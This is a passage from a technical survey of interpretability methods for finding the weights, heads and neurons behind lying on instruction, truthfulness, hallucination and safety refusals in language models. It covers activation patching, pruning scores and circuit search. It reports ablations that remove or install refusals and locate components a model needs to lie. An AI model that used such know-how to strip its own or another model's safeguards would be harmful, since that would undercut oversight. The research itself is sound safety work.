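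The researchers used activation patching to copy the outputs of attention heads from the honest run into the lying run. Copying layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy on scientific facts from 2% to 63%. They then repeated the copying on 50 statements, leaving out one head at a time, and found 46 heads (0.9% of the model's total) whose omission lowered accuracy. Copying only those 46 worked better than copying all five layers. The table shows how well copying the same heads worked on other subjects.

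| Subject | Told to be honest | Told to lie | Told to lie, honest activations copied in | Told to be honest, lying activations copied in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 96.2% | 4.4% | 83.0% | 19.5% |
| Cities | 83.9% | 4.5% | 68.8% | 48.2% |
| Companies | 98.4% | 3.1% | 72.1% | 9.3% |
| Animals | 89.9% | 5.1% | 63.5% | 13.1% |
| Inventions | 81.1% | 19.7% | 40.2% | 35.4% |
| Chemical elements | 64.8% | 15.1% | 46.0% | 40.0% |

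Patching worked in both directions, which is good evidence that these heads carry something that determines whether the model answers correctly. But for inventions and elements, the patched accuracy was no better than guessing, so the intervention disrupted the lying but did not restore accuracy. With a different instruction to lie, patching restored nearly all the lost accuracy on every subject.

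This is evidence from intervention, but only about activations. The two runs use the same weights and differ only in their prompts, so the experiment can't show which weights create the difference. It also can't separate lying from following some other instruction to give wrong answers. One prompt might have helped, because it asked the model to swap the labels "True" and "False" without mentioning deceit. But the model mostly answered correctly anyway, which left little for patching to change.

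Huan and colleagues instead searched for the attention heads whose removal most reduced lying, working mainly with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose questions the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when asked plainly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. Removing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced false answers to the level of ordinary hallucination. In one example, they told the model to make up an answer about who Jeff Bezos is. It described a line cook from New Orleans, but with 20 heads removed it described the founder of Amazon.

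Setting a head's output to zero throughout a text has the same effect as deleting the head's weights, so this result concerns weights, though only in very large groups. The heads are necessary for this model to lie when instructed, but they probably don't store the facts, since the answers become correct when the heads are zeroed.

The components located for lying may only pass on the instruction to lie. Huan and colleagues found that, around layers 11 and 12, the positions just before the answer take in information from words such as "lie" in the prompt, and that blocking that information also disrupted the lying. A model that can no longer use the instruction would answer truthfully by default.

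### Heads for truthful answers

Kenneth Li and others introduced Inference-Time Intervention in 2023. According to Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Multiple Dimensions of Trustworthiness in LLMs via Sparse Activation Control*, the method trains a probe on each attention head, selects the most effective group of heads and adjusts their outputs. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* credits this work with showing that such adjustments make answers more truthful. This shows that the heads' outputs can influence truthfulness, but not that the model normally determines truth there, because an adjustment can add a signal that the head would not have produced by itself.

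Xiao and colleagues argued that probes are a poor guide to which heads to choose, so they used path patching, a method related to activation patching that traces an effect along particular connections. They studied three behaviours in Llama-2-13b-chat: correcting a false premise, declining to state a preference, and answering harmless questions that sound dangerous. Only the first concerns truthfulness. One false-premise question states that the sun rises in the west, then asks roughly how long it is from sunrise to sunset.

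The heads they found for false premises had only two in common with those for the other behaviours. This might suggest that truthfulness and safety use separate heads, but the comparison with random heads weakens that conclusion considerably:

| Heads adjusted | Corrects false premises | Declines to state a preference | Answers harmless questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 10.8% | 67% |
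| Random | 84.7% | 10.0% | 69% |
| Heads with the best probes | 82.3% | 12.5% | 67.5% |
| Heads from path patching | 85.2% | 62.5% | 96% |

Which heads the researchers adjust clearly matters for the last two behaviours, but hardly matters for false premises. On that 209-question test, the selected heads beat the random ones by one question. Xiao and colleagues say that random heads have almost no effect, which is wrong for false premises, the one behaviour related to truth. Their method changes the activations, not the weights.

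### "Truth neurons"

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Neurons*, looked for smaller units, in both MLP and attention layers. They used a version of TruthfulQA with two possible answers, A and B, and scored each unit by integrated gradients:

$$\text{Attr}(n) = (n - n_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(n_0+\alpha(n-n_0)\big)}{\partial n}\,d\alpha$$

Here $n$ is the unit's activation, $n_0$ is its activation for a baseline input, and $f$ is the probability of an answer. The score multiplies the change in activation by the average gradient of $f$ between $n_0$ and $n$, so it is less likely than SNIP to miss the effect of a large change.

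They subtracted each unit's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, and kept units that favoured the right answer across many questions. They selected candidates on half the data and ran their statistical tests on the other half. They then set the selected units' activations to zero, and did the same to equal numbers of random units as a control.

| Model | TruthfulQA, intact | TruthfulQA, random units zeroed | TruthfulQA, selected units zeroed | MMLU, intact → selected units zeroed |
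|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.7% | 65.9% | 58.6% | 62.1% → 62.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 55.6% | 55.5% | 49.9% | 51.9% → 44.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 50.8% | 51.4% | 49.4% | 50.8% → 28.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.2% | 62.1% | 43.3% | 61.3% → 53.9% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58.1% | 58.5% | 50.0% | 45.2% → 44.7% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 61.9% | 61.9% | 49.4% | 58.7% → 55.7% |

The selected units clearly matter more than random ones. Li, Cao and colleagues take the similar drops in MMLU and TriviaQA scores as evidence that the units encode truth in general. But MMLU and TriviaQA measure knowledge, and both tests, like TruthfulQA, ask the model to choose between listed answers. The units might therefore help the model recall facts or match an answer to its letter. In OLMo-2-7B, scores fall far more on MMLU than on TruthfulQA, which looks more like general damage than a loss of truthfulness.

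The search used only questions the model had answered correctly, to try to control for knowledge. With two options per question, however, a model that guesses is right about half the time. OLMo-2-7B scored 51%, so many of the answers that passed this filter may have been lucky guesses.

### "Hallucination neurons"

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, compared right and wrong answers to different questions. They sampled ten answers to each TriviaQA question, and kept 1,000 questions that a model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. Each MLP neuron's contribution at an answer token is

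$$c_j = \frac{|z_j|\,\|w_j\|_2}{\|h\|_2}$$

where $z_j$ is its activation, $w_j$ its outgoing weights and $h$ the MLP layer's total output. This resembles a Wanda score for a whole neuron, but $\|w_j\|_2$ is the same for every text, so any difference between right and wrong answers comes from the activations.

A classifier with a penalty that favours using few neurons predicted which answers were wrong. In six models, it used less than 0.1% of the neurons and was 70% to 84% accurate on TriviaQA, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used random neurons. It usually also worked on biomedical questions and questions about invented subjects, but in Llama-3.1-8B it did worse than guessing on the invented subjects.

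To test causation, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, which is equivalent to multiplying their outgoing weights. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, abandon correct answers when challenged and comply with harmful requests. The researchers conclude that the neurons, which they found by searching for hallucination, encode the broader behaviour of over-compliance, a tendency to give users what they ask for even at the expense of truth or safety.

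The classifiers also worked on the pretrained models, and instruction tuning had generally changed these neurons' weights less than those of other neurons. Both findings suggest that the signal began in pretraining. But models usually can't answer the questions they always get wrong, so the neurons might also respond to unfamiliar subjects.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in two models with about 4 billion weights. Two to nine neurons again predicted wrong answers, very well for biomedical questions but only modestly for questions from web searches.

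The causal evidence was much weaker. Zeroing nine neurons in Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6% to 47.2%, while zeroing random neurons from the same layers gave 48.2%. The drop is statistically significant, but zeroing neurons that cause hallucinations should make answers more accurate, or at least no worse. Doubling the nine neurons' activations also lowered accuracy slightly, to 49.0%. Cavus and colleagues didn't test other abilities, and acknowledge that general damage could explain the effects.

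The selected neurons also seem to be a sample from a larger group that carries the same information. When several neurons carry nearly the same signal, a classifier that favours few neurons picks one of them more or less arbitrarily. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma, 19 had a correlation above 0.7 with a neuron the classifier had left out. No neuron was selected on all three sets of questions, yet a classifier trained on one set still did better than chance on the others.

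### Scoring individual weights for lying

None of these studies uses SNIP, Wanda or set difference to find weights that matter for dishonest answers but not honest ones. In the closest experiment, Fu and colleagues computed Wanda scores partly on correct answers from TruthfulQA, which another model had expanded with explanations. The added texts were all true, so the scores were not based on a comparison of true and false answers. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding these texts lowered the average accuracy of the probes more often than it raised it, usually by less than a percentage point.

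A better study would start with questions that the model answers correctly every time, in several wordings and without multiple-choice options. For each question it would pair an honest answer with a dishonest one of the same length and form, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. It should also include false answers that aren't lies, such as wrong options the model writes for a quiz, because otherwise the search might find weights that help produce any false statement. The researchers could then compute signed SNIP scores on the dishonest answers and exclude weights that matter for the honest ones.

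After deleting the selected weights, researchers would need to test the model with and without the instruction to lie. The invented figures below are for true/false questions that the intact model answers correctly 95% of the time when told to be honest and 5% of the time when told to lie.

| What the deleted weights do | Accuracy when told to be honest | Accuracy when told to lie |
|---|---|---|
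| Nothing relevant | 95% | 5% |
| Store the facts | 50% | 50% |
| Produce lies | 95% | 95% |
| Follow instructions in general | 95% | 95% |

Researchers who measured only lying could mistake the second row for a partial success, because false answers fall from 95% to 50%. The risk is real, since Orgad and colleagues couldn't separate factual knowledge from other abilities with a similar method. The last two rows look identical, and researchers would need to test other instructions, such as answering in capital letters, to tell them apart.

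## Testing whether the selected weights are the right ones

If deleting a set of weights ends a behaviour, at least some of those weights matter. But many of the others may be irrelevant, and another search might find a quite different set that works just as well. Researchers have checked for these problems by placing a behaviour in known weights to see whether the search finds them, by deleting the lowest-ranked weights as well as the highest, and by repeating the search on new data.

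### Planting the answer

In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2024), Chang, Thomason and Jia tested methods for finding the weights that store memorised text. They put a new piece of information into a small, chosen set of weights, then checked whether each method could find those weights. They also used text that the model had memorised in ordinary training. Nobody knows which weights store this text, so they removed the neurons each method selected and measured the effect on the model's memory of the text.

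*Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) reports that, in benchmarks, searches can find neurons that contribute to a memorised text, but removing these neurons often damages the model's memory of other texts too. The methods tested included some adapted from pruning.

When researchers plant a fact in known weights, they can measure how many of those weights a method finds and how much better it does than chance. An ablation test can't measure either. Suppose they plant a fact in 1,000 of a model's million weights, and a method selects 1,000 candidates. Random guessing would get about one right. A method that gets 300 right has missed 70% of the planted weights but has still done 300 times better than chance.

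Information planted for the test may not resemble what a model learns in ordinary training, which can change every weight. A method that finds a compact planted fact might therefore do much worse on a behaviour spread through the model. The test also counts only the weights that create a signal as correct, so a method would fail if it picked an attention head that carries the signal.

Later work on memorisation has not always planted a known answer to check against. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) trained small image-style classifiers on the attention weights of three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. The term "attention weights" usually refers to activations that determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, rather than to learned weights. The paper describes its localisation as indirect because it comes from analysing the classifiers.

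None of the refusal searches described so far had a known set of responsible weights to check against either. Researchers should be able to create one by training only 1,000 chosen weights until a model refuses to discuss cheese. They could then see whether SNIP or Wanda finds those weights.

### Deleting the least and most important rows

Without a planted answer, a ranking can still make predictions. Deleting the weights at the bottom should do little harm, and deleting those at the top should do a lot. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, used this idea to compare seven ways of ranking whole rows:

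- random order
- magnitude, averaged over the row
- a version of Wanda that adds up the scores in a row, $s_i = \sum_j |W_{ij}|\cdot \mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$, where $\mathrm{RMS}(X_j)$ is the typical size of the $j$th input
- mean activation, the average absolute size of the row's output
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and divides the credit for it among earlier parts of the model, one layer at a time
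- integrated gradients, which the search for "truth neurons" also used
- a consensus, which averages a row's ranks under LRP and integrated gradients.

They ranked all the rows of a model's attention and MLP matrices together, about 1.4 million rows in LLaMA-3.1-8B. They then zeroed either the highest-ranked or the lowest-ranked 30% and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. The last column gives average accuracy on eight standard tests after zeroing the lowest-ranked rows.

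| Ranking | Perplexity, bottom 30% zeroed | Perplexity, top 30% zeroed | Accuracy, bottom 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.6% |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.8% |
| Wanda, summed over rows | 360,083 | 976,078 | 28.5% |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 29.9% |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 29.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 98 | 1,400,000 | 38.3% |
| Consensus | 66 | 1,540,000 | 39.2% |

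The intact model has a perplexity of 10.6 and an accuracy of 67.1%.

Eswar and colleagues judge a ranking by the difference between the two perplexities, which they call the validity gap. This seems a poor summary. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size, about 128,000 here, so every figure in the second column comes from a broken model. LRP has by far the largest gap only because its broken model has the highest perplexity. Even magnitude has a gap of nearly a million, although zeroing the rows it ranked least important was as destructive as zeroing random ones.

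The first column is more informative, and integrated gradients and the consensus clearly do better on it. The evidence for LRP is weaker. Its perplexity of 830 is far below that of random selection, but the model's accuracy was no better than that of the models with perplexities in the hundreds of thousands. With only 10% of the rows zeroed, accuracy was 58.4% for integrated gradients, 32.5% for LRP and 31.3% for random rows.

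LRP looks even weaker against a control in which Eswar and colleagues removed the same number of rows from each layer as LRP did, but chose the rows at random. Perplexity was 459, lower than with LRP's own choice, and the result in Qwen3-8B was similar, 649 with random rows against 724 with LRP's. So LRP had found layers that can lose some rows, but its choice of rows within them added nothing on this measure. The same control for integrated gradients raised perplexity from 98 to 1,301, which is good evidence that the method's choice of rows mattered.

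### Why Wanda did badly on rows

Wanda's result says little about the searches for safety weights, because Sun, Liu and colleagues designed the score to compare weights within a row.

Unlike SNIP, Wanda leaves out $|\delta_i|$, the effect of the row's output on the loss. This hardly matters when comparing weights within a row, but $|\delta_i|$ may account for most of the difference in importance between rows. Adding up absolute values also ignores cancellation between inputs and favours long rows. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a row in the MLP's last matrix has 14,336 weights, while rows elsewhere have 4,096.

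Eswar and colleagues also report that in two of their five models, zeroing the rows Wanda ranked lowest did more damage than zeroing the rows it ranked highest. But nearly all these perplexities are again so high that the models no longer predict text usefully, and random selection showed the same reversal in four of the five models.

In Gemma-3-12B, Wanda and mean activation beat the other methods at first. Zeroing the 10% of rows ranked lowest by integrated gradients reduced accuracy from 69.2% to 65.2%, while zeroing the lowest 10% by Wanda or mean activation left perplexity and accuracy exactly the same. The exact match suggests that these rows have no effect when the model processes text. Gemma 3 also accepts images, so the rows may belong to the part of the model that processes images.

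### Installing refusals

Rows that matter for predicting Wikipedia text may be unrelated to refusing. In a second test, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that push a chat model towards a compliant opening more strongly on harmful requests than on similar harmless ones, and avoided rows important for ordinary text. Zeroing these rows should make the model refuse more often.

They ran LRP, integrated gradients and random selection on four chat models, and the consensus and mean activation on one. They did not run magnitude or Wanda, and SNIP was in neither test. The experiment therefore can't show which pruning score finds refusal weights best, a task for which researchers have mostly used SNIP and Wanda.

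LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct's original refusal rates ranged from 2.4% for harmful requests about law to 48.8% for those involving hate. With LRP, integrated gradients or the consensus, refusals on hate and crime rose to between 82% and 95%. Mean activation lowered refusals on hate to 12.4%, but the comparison is unfair because its score has no sign and can't distinguish rows that increase refusals from rows that reduce them.

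To check that the choice of rows mattered and not just the choice of layers, the researchers again zeroed random rows in the same layers, using three random draws per subject. The table compares the results with those from zeroing the rows LRP selected, and includes two of the side effects. Before zeroing, the model refused about 30% of harmless requests that look harmful and solved 51% of a set of school maths problems.

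| Subject | Harmful requests refused, LRP rows zeroed | Harmful requests refused, random rows zeroed | Harmless look-alikes refused, LRP rows zeroed | Maths problems solved, LRP rows zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 81.4% | 27.4% | 78% | 29% |
| Crime | 92.6% | 26.4% | 88% | 19% |
| Adult content | 49.8% | 4.3% | 68% | 23% |
| Medical | 76.8% | 0.3% | 62% | 0% |
| Legal | 56.0% | 0.5% | 68% | 0% |

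LRP's choice of rows within layers clearly matters here, unlike in the Wikipedia test, but its lead over the random rows overstates its effect. On hate, LRP's rows raised refusals by about 33 points. The lead is 54 points because the random rows lowered refusals from 48.8% to 27.4%.

The medical result has the largest lead but is probably the least informative. It required zeroing 10% of the rows, after which the model solved no maths problems and scored 23% on MMLU, slightly below chance. In the base version of this model, zeroing a random 10% of rows raised perplexity above 20,000, so the control model was most likely writing gibberish, which the refusal classifier wouldn't count as refusing. A better test would compare refusals against a control model that had lost as much general ability as the model with LRP's rows zeroed.

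The side effects also undermine the claim that the change is selective. Refusals of plainly harmless requests on hate and crime stayed at or below 8% with all three methods, but the model now refused most harmless requests that merely look harmful. The small rise in perplexity on these subjects, 2 to 4 points, hid a large drop in maths performance.

The rows that LRP ranks highest for refusal are only slightly concentrated in the first two matrices of the MLP. Eswar and colleagues describe refusal as concentrated there because those matrices contain 77.6% of the top-ranked rows, but they also contain two thirds of all the rows in this model.

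The rows they zeroed suppress refusals. Whatever produces the refusals is among the rows they left in place, so they are right not to claim that the zeroed rows are necessary for refusing.

### Repeating the search on ten datasets

Li and colleagues tested whether methods for finding safety weights select the same weights when the data change. They ran each method on ten datasets of harmful requests. One was the dataset from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples of the same size from one larger collection. The table shows the intersection over union for all ten selections together, before and after removing the weights that matter most for ordinary instructions. The ranges cover different models and, for SNIP and Wanda, different cut-offs.

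| Method | Unit | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in small matrices added during fine-tuning | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Much of the disagreement came from changing the source of the data. Using SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time, after removing general-purpose weights. Adding another sample from the large collection last reduced the overlap by 3.3%, while adding the original dataset last reduced it by 23.7%. Testing with ten samples from one source would have made the search look much more stable than it is.

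Li and colleagues could reproduce only the first of the two stages of the method in *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*. The first stage looks for the depth at which a model starts to process harmful and harmless requests differently, and this depth was similar across all ten datasets. The second stage sets the exact boundaries of the block of safety layers by strengthening or weakening groups of layers and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions. The original code for counting refusals wasn't available, and neither keyword matching nor a GPT-4 judge reproduced the published counts. On new sets of questions, the refusal counts for Llama-2-7B-chat peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, but the method needs a single peak. These results weaken the claim that there is a single block with clear edges, but not the claim that something relevant happens in the middle layers.

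Repeatability can't show that a selection is correct. Ranking weights by magnitude would give an overlap of exactly 1 between datasets, because it uses no data. Wanda's score combines a weight's magnitude, which is the same on every dataset, with its inputs, which change. This may be why Wanda was more repeatable than SNIP.

Eswar and colleagues have direct evidence for this. When they ranked LLaMA-3.1-8B's rows with 8 sample texts instead of 128, Wanda's bottom 30% hardly changed, with an overlap of 0.98, while LRP's overlap was 0.64 and that of integrated gradients 0.76. Yet integrated gradients made much the better choice of rows to delete. (Their introduction says that the most repeatable ranking also lowered refusals, but this runs two rankings together. Wanda was the most repeatable, and mean activation lowered refusals.)

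### How much overlap to expect by chance

Li and colleagues compare their figures with the ideal of 1 and call them low to moderate. Compared with chance, they are enormous. If two searches each select a random fraction $q$ of the weights, they share $q^2$ of the weights on average and together cover $2q - q^2$, so the expected overlap is roughly

$$\frac{q^2}{2q-q^2} = \frac{q}{2-q}$$

For $q$ = 1% this is 0.005. With ten random selections, a weight counts as shared only if all ten include it, and the overlap is about

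$$\frac{q^{10}}{1-(1-q)^{10}}$$

which is roughly $10^{-19}$ for $q$ = 1%. In a model with 7 billion weights, ten such selections would almost certainly have no weight in common. SNIP's overlap at this cut-off in Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.29. Even the 0.01 that NLSR scored on one model is tens of thousands of times the chance level for its cut-off of 20%.

Overlap above chance is very weak evidence that the weights are specific to refusal, however, because many weights score highly on any English text. A more useful baseline would be the number of weights that the refusal searches share with ten searches for something unrelated, such as recipes.

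The overlap also falls as more datasets are compared, even if any two searches agree equally well. Suppose each search selects 100 weights, of which 80 are the same every time and 20 are selected by no other search. Two searches share 80 of the 120 weights they select between them, an overlap of 0.67. Ten searches share 80 of 280, an overlap of 0.29. If 35 of the 80 stable weights are general-purpose, and removing them doesn't change the rest of the selection, the overlap across ten searches drops to 45/245, or 0.18.

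Li and colleagues report these figures for SNIP on Llama-2-7B-chat at one pair of cut-offs. The example works backwards from them, so it can't show that four fifths of each selection is stable. But it shows that an overlap of 0.29 is compatible with a large stable core, and that removing general-purpose weights can lower the overlap without making the remaining weights less stable. Reporting how many weights appear in at least eight or nine of the ten selections would be more informative than counting only those that appear in all ten.

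### Back-ups and breaking points

Two searches can also disagree because of redundancy, which means that the model has more than one way to do the same thing. Suppose a model refuses whenever the combined contribution of two weights is greater than 1, and each contributes 2. Zeroing either weight leaves a total of 2, so the model still refuses. It stops refusing only when both weights are zeroed.

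If either of two weights can produce a behaviour without the other, an ablation test that removes one weight at a time would make both look unimportant. If the first weight looks slightly more important on one dataset and the second on another, searches that return a single weight will select a different one for each dataset, though both have found part of the mechanism.

Back-ups can't fully explain the results of Li and colleagues. Wei and colleagues stopped most refusals by deleting weights selected with SNIP and Wanda, so their selection must have included enough of any back-ups to disable them. If deleting a different selection also stops refusals, some other feature of the model must help explain why.

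If the threshold in the example were 3 instead of 1, the two weights would still contribute 4 in total and the model would refuse, but zeroing either one would leave 2 and end the behaviour. One search could then return the first weight and another search the second, and both results would pass an ablation test. This is the opposite of redundancy, because the behaviour needs both weights.

This distinction affects how to read the refusal-installing test. Zeroing the rows selected by either LRP or integrated gradients made models refuse more, although the Jaccard overlap between the two methods' top 1% of rows was only 0.03 to 0.06. (Eswar and colleagues take this to mean that 3 to 6 of every 100 rows are shared, but the correct figure is 6 to 11, because two sets of equal size with overlap $J$ share a fraction $2J/(1+J)$ of their rows.) Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a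 redundant subspace. But these rows help the model comply, and if compliance had effective back-ups, zeroing one set would have left the model complying. The result seems more consistent with compliance depending on several sets of rows, so that zeroing any one of them disrupts it.

The choice of method also seems to influence the selection more than the choice of subject does. In Qwen3-8B, the rows LRP selected for hate and for crime overlapped by 0.445, while the rows LRP and integrated gradients selected for hate overlapped by only 0.049. Both overlaps are well above the chance level of 0.005, but anyone who used a single method would think the location is better defined than it is.

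If two searches on different data select partly different sets of weights, deleting different parts of those sets could distinguish between the possible explanations. The table gives the simplest prediction for each explanation.

| Why the sets differ | Delete only the shared weights | Delete only those unique to the first set | Delete those unique to either set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stable core plus noise | Behaviour stops | No effect | No effect |
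| Back-ups, one in each set | No effect | No effect | Behaviour stops |
| Breaking points, one in each set | No effect | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops |

A real model may well combine all of these. Li and colleagues measured only overlap and left its relation to behaviour for later work, so their results don't favour any row of the table. They suggest, among other explanations, that the region may have no precise boundary, which would resemble the first row, or that other parts of the model may compensate when researchers freeze the selected weights. Wei and colleagues suggested similar compensation after their own freezing experiment.

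Refusal could therefore still have a location even if the selections are unstable. But the instability is a reason not to call any one selection "the safety region", since a different dataset or method would have selected different weights.

### Repeatable but not separate

Ponkshe and colleagues found no cleanly separable safety subspace. Whether safety is separable is a different question from whether different searches find the same weights, since weights that turn up in every search could still matter as much for maths as for safety. Li and colleagues connect Ponkshe and colleagues' finding with their own, and think that safety probably emerges from components that also serve other abilities.

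The remaining overlap complicates that view a little. Even without the weights most important for ordinary instructions, the weights selected by SNIP and Wanda still overlapped across ten datasets, at a level of 0.15 to 0.37. Something repeatable is left, but it may not be safety, since these weights might simply help the model to apologise.

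## Finding circuits and patching activations

Pruning scores rank weights one at a time, so they can't show how the selected weights work together. A circuit search instead looks for a small set of edges (connections between attention heads and MLP layers) that together reproduce a behaviour (*Mechanist*, 2026). Most of these searches use activation patching or an estimate of it.

### Activation patching

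Suppose a model reads "When Anna and Tom went to the market, Tom gave a pear to" and should continue with "Anna". Researchers call this task indirect object identification. Patching tests which components the answer depends on, as in this example with invented numbers:

1. Choose a measure of the behaviour. Here it is the model's logit for "Anna" minus its logit for "Tom". (Logits are the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities.)
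2. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its activations. The measure is 3.0.
3. Run a corrupted prompt that differs only in the second "Tom", which becomes "Anna". The right answer is now "Tom", and the measure is −1.0.
4. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one attention head's output with its saved value from the clean run, and let all later layers compute as usual. The measure is 2.0.

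The head's share of the difference is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{2.0-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)} = 0.75$$

Recoveries don't have to add up to 1. If this head passes its output to a second head, patching either one might recover 0.75.

Like comparison data in a pruning search, the corrupted prompt helps filter out components that aren't specific to the behaviour. Components that only handle English grammar have nearly the same activations on both prompts, so patching them changes little. The model still needs those components, so patching finds the ones that process the difference between the prompts rather than everything the answer depends on.

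Patching in the opposite direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one, tests whether the clean activation is necessary. The two directions can give different results when a model has backup components.

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component. That is manageable for the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, but the same model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and each can be patched at every position in the prompt.

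### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. It multiplies the change in each activation by the gradient of the measure $M$ with respect to that activation, computed in the corrupted run:

$$\Delta M \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}$$

The formula takes two forward passes and one backward pass to compute. If the head's output were a single number that rose from 0.5 to 1.5, and the gradient were 2.5, the estimated change would be 1.0 × 2.5 = 2.5. The true change in the example was 3.0, so the estimated recovery is 0.625 instead of 0.75.

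SNIP makes the same kind of first-order estimate, but for a weight that moves to zero. The two are easy to compare at a single position, where $\delta_i$ is again the effect of a small change in output $i$. Leaving signs aside,

$$\text{SNIP: } W_{ij}\,x_j\,\delta_i \qquad\qquad \text{attribution patching: } W_{ij}\,(x_j^{\text{clean}} - x_j^{\text{corrupted}})\,\delta_i$$

A weight of 0.5 whose input is 20 on both prompts, with $\delta_i = 1$, has a SNIP score of 10. Attribution patching gives it a score of zero because its contribution doesn't change between the prompts. Identifying such a weight as general-purpose with SNIP requires a second dataset.

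### When the estimate is wrong

Like SNIP, attribution patching can fail when a change is large. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) compared the method's estimates with the true effects of patching in 14 combinations of model and task. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head known to detect repeated names ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4.

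With $d$ for the change in activation, they write the error as

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} = \tfrac12\,d^\top H\,d + \text{remainder}$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the measure with respect to the activation. This is the same kind of term that Optimal Brain Damage used to score weights. Most of the curvature comes from the layers after the patched component, so checking how strongly the component itself bends doesn't predict the error.

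Zhang and Wang compute the curvature term with one extra backward pass per component. Adding this term raised the misranked head to 12th place. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the error on indirect object identification from 20% to 8%, and splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to under 4%.

The correction can also overshoot. For the same task in Pythia-410M, one step raised the error from 22% to 47%, though five steps lowered it to 18%. Factual recall was the hardest case. Even with five steps, the error in Pythia-410M fell only from 69% to 64%. Researchers who use attribution patching to locate facts should therefore confirm their top candidates with real patches.

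### Automated circuit discovery

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, which applies patching to edges. It takes pairs of matched prompts, a measure and a threshold. ACDC starts with all the model's edges and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the information passing along it with the corrupted version. If the model's output changes by less than the threshold, ACDC permanently removes the edge; otherwise, it keeps the edge. ACDC returns the edges that remain.

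GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, and ACDC has to run the model for each one. The result also depends on the order of the tests. Suppose edges A and B are each enough to produce the right answer. If ACDC tests A first, it removes A because the answer doesn't change, then keeps B because B is now essential. Testing B first would leave A instead, so either order misses half of the mechanism.

Edge attribution patching, or EAP, avoids the repeated runs. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, its score is

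$$s(u\to v) = (a_u^{\text{clean}} - a_u^{\text{corrupted}})^\top\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z_v$ is the input to $v$. As *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains, two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to rank every edge for a pair of prompts. Researchers then keep the edges with the highest scores. Since each score assumes that everything else stays the same, EAP can miss back-ups too.

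EAP has the same errors as attribution patching. Suppose the measure is the output of a hidden unit that turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The unit's input is −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one. Patching in the clean input raises the output from 0 to 2, but the gradient at −1 is zero, so the estimated effect is zero.

A variant called EAP-IG uses integrated gradients, as the search for "truth neurons" did. In this example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the way from −1 to 2 and 1 for the rest, so its average is 2/3. Multiplying that by the change of 3 gives 2, the correct answer. The amount of computation grows with the number of points in the average. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, recommends EAP-IG as the default.

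An edge's score can also change sign between prompts, because an edge that helps on one example may hinder on another. Its average score then depends on which examples the researchers use. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, recomputed EAP-IG scores on many resampled versions of the data and discarded edges whose scores didn't have a consistent sign. They also used integer programming to choose the whole set of edges together, instead of the usual method of adding them one at a time.

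### Learned masks

A third approach trains a mask, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 with one for each component, edge or weight. At 1, a component works normally, and at 0, it takes its value from the corrupted run. Gradient descent adjusts the mask while the model's own weights stay fixed. Most versions minimise

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{size of the mask}$$

so that the mask keeps as little as possible. Each value of $\lambda$ gives a circuit of one size, and researchers who want several sizes have to train several masks. The training can also be unstable.

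Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, train a single ranking for all sizes. At each step they draw a random budget $k$ and convert the components' scores $s_i$ into mask values:

$$\alpha_i = \sigma(s_i + c_k), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = k$$

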